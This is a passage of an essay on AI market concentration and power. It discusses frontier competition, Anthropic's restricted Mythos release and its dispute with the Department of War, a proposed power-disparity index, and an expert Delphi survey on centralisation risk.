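Korinek and Vipra nevertheless expected strong pressure towards a market with only a few firms. Training is a fixed cost, so it favours companies with many customers. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. The same model can also write code and help with medical diagnosis, so a company that has trained it for one industry can enter another cheaply. Customers used to one system may not want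 to learn another. Korinek and Vipra also worried that one laboratory could pull far ahead by using its AI to help build the next.

Fixed costs have been rising fast, making it more and more expensive to enter at the frontier. Korinek and Vipra estimate that the compute used to train the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 4.1 each year over 15 years.

Since then, many companies have kept up reasonably well. By mid-June 2026, ten months after GPT-5 came out, at least six other companies had models that scored higher than it on Epoch AI's index: Anthropic, Google, Meta, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. So the market for good models doesn't seem to have tipped towards a monopoly. There was less competition at the very top, where only OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have had models above 156 points.

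Scores are only an indirect guide to market power, because customers may pay more for a small improvement or stay with a worse product out of habit. Fogelson and colleagues therefore consider revenue a particularly important measure. It reflects what customers think a better model is worth, and the leaders can't keep multiplying their spending unless revenue grows too. A company that leads by a few points but can't charge more for its model would have trouble paying to stay ahead.

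Korinek and Vipra suggest keeping the market open through measures such as shared data, public computing resources and rules that make switching easier. They add that safety may require some central control over powerful AI, which could work against these measures.

### Keeping a capability for selected users

A company can also extend its lead by choosing who may use its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in the Project Glasswing programme were already using it to find and repair flaws before the public had access to the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, although organisations may also have been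 searching harder.

A trained model is a non-rival resource, but Anthropic chose to make this one exclusive, with good reason, because the same skill would help attackers. The benefits still spread far beyond the partners, since a repaired program is safer for everyone who installs the update. But Anthropic gained some power over organisations outside the programme, whose own software had to wait. That power lasts only until somebody else builds a model with equal skill. If open-weight models need four to seven months to catch up, defenders have about that long to make their repairs. Rankings of public models will also understate a company's lead while it holds its best model back.

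### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, the US Department of War wanted to use the models of Anthropic, a US company, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, while OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

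Neither side could simply overrule the other. Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, and the government could take away its business. But Anthropic couldn't veto the department's plans, because the department could buy a similar model elsewhere. If Anthropic had been years ahead of everyone else, the department would have found it much harder to do without its models, but the government would also have had a much stronger reason to force the company to cooperate.

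Short leads therefore make it harder for one company to dictate to a government. They also make it harder for a company to hold a government to limits that the law doesn't impose, because a competitor can accept the terms the company refused. The same limits would hold across several companies only if they all agreed to them or a legislature wrote them into law.

### An index of power itself

Researchers have proposed an AI Power Disparity Index to track how AI is changing the balance of power among groups such as technology companies, policymakers and civil society. It would record what resources one actor has, how it can use them to influence another, which of the other's decisions it can affect, and how much more or less likely it makes each decision. It would also account for what the first actor gives up to exert influence and what the second gives up to resist it.

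In the Anthropic case, the company's resource was its model, and it used contract terms to influence the department's decisions about surveillance and weapons. The hardest thing to measure would be how much Anthropic changed those decisions, because that requires knowing what the department would have done otherwise, a problem that Dahl's definition of power also had.

For now the index is a framework without data. Its designers suggest that experts from the affected groups should choose the indicators and decide how to combine them. A company that gained compute but lost a court case might rise or fall on the index, depending on the weights chosen. The index covers only power over others, so it wouldn't record a gain in what everybody can do.

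### What 272 experts thought

They recommend the Delphi method for this work, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied this method to 24 risks from AI. Experts from 37 countries answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. They judged the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

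The centralisation of power scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity, practically level with the three highest risks at 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments went on as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 25%. They put the chance at 11% if organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. (If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have.)

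The experts agreed that people who use AI were extremely vulnerable to this risk. They agreed much less about how likely a catastrophe was, especially for risks like this one that have no historical record. An average can hide this disagreement. If a quarter of the experts had said 60% and the rest had said 4%, the average would also have been 18%.

The experts were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had volunteered, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues. In other studies, specialists have often given higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters. The survey also came before the restricted release of Mythos and Anthropic's dispute with the government, either of which might have changed some answers.

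The definition of catastrophe makes the 18% even harder to interpret. It included more than a million deaths, irreversible worldwide authoritarian rule, and financial losses above $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of a year's world output. An expert who expected a few AI companies to cost their customers more than $100 billion and an expert who expected a permanent dictatorship could both have called the result catastrophic.
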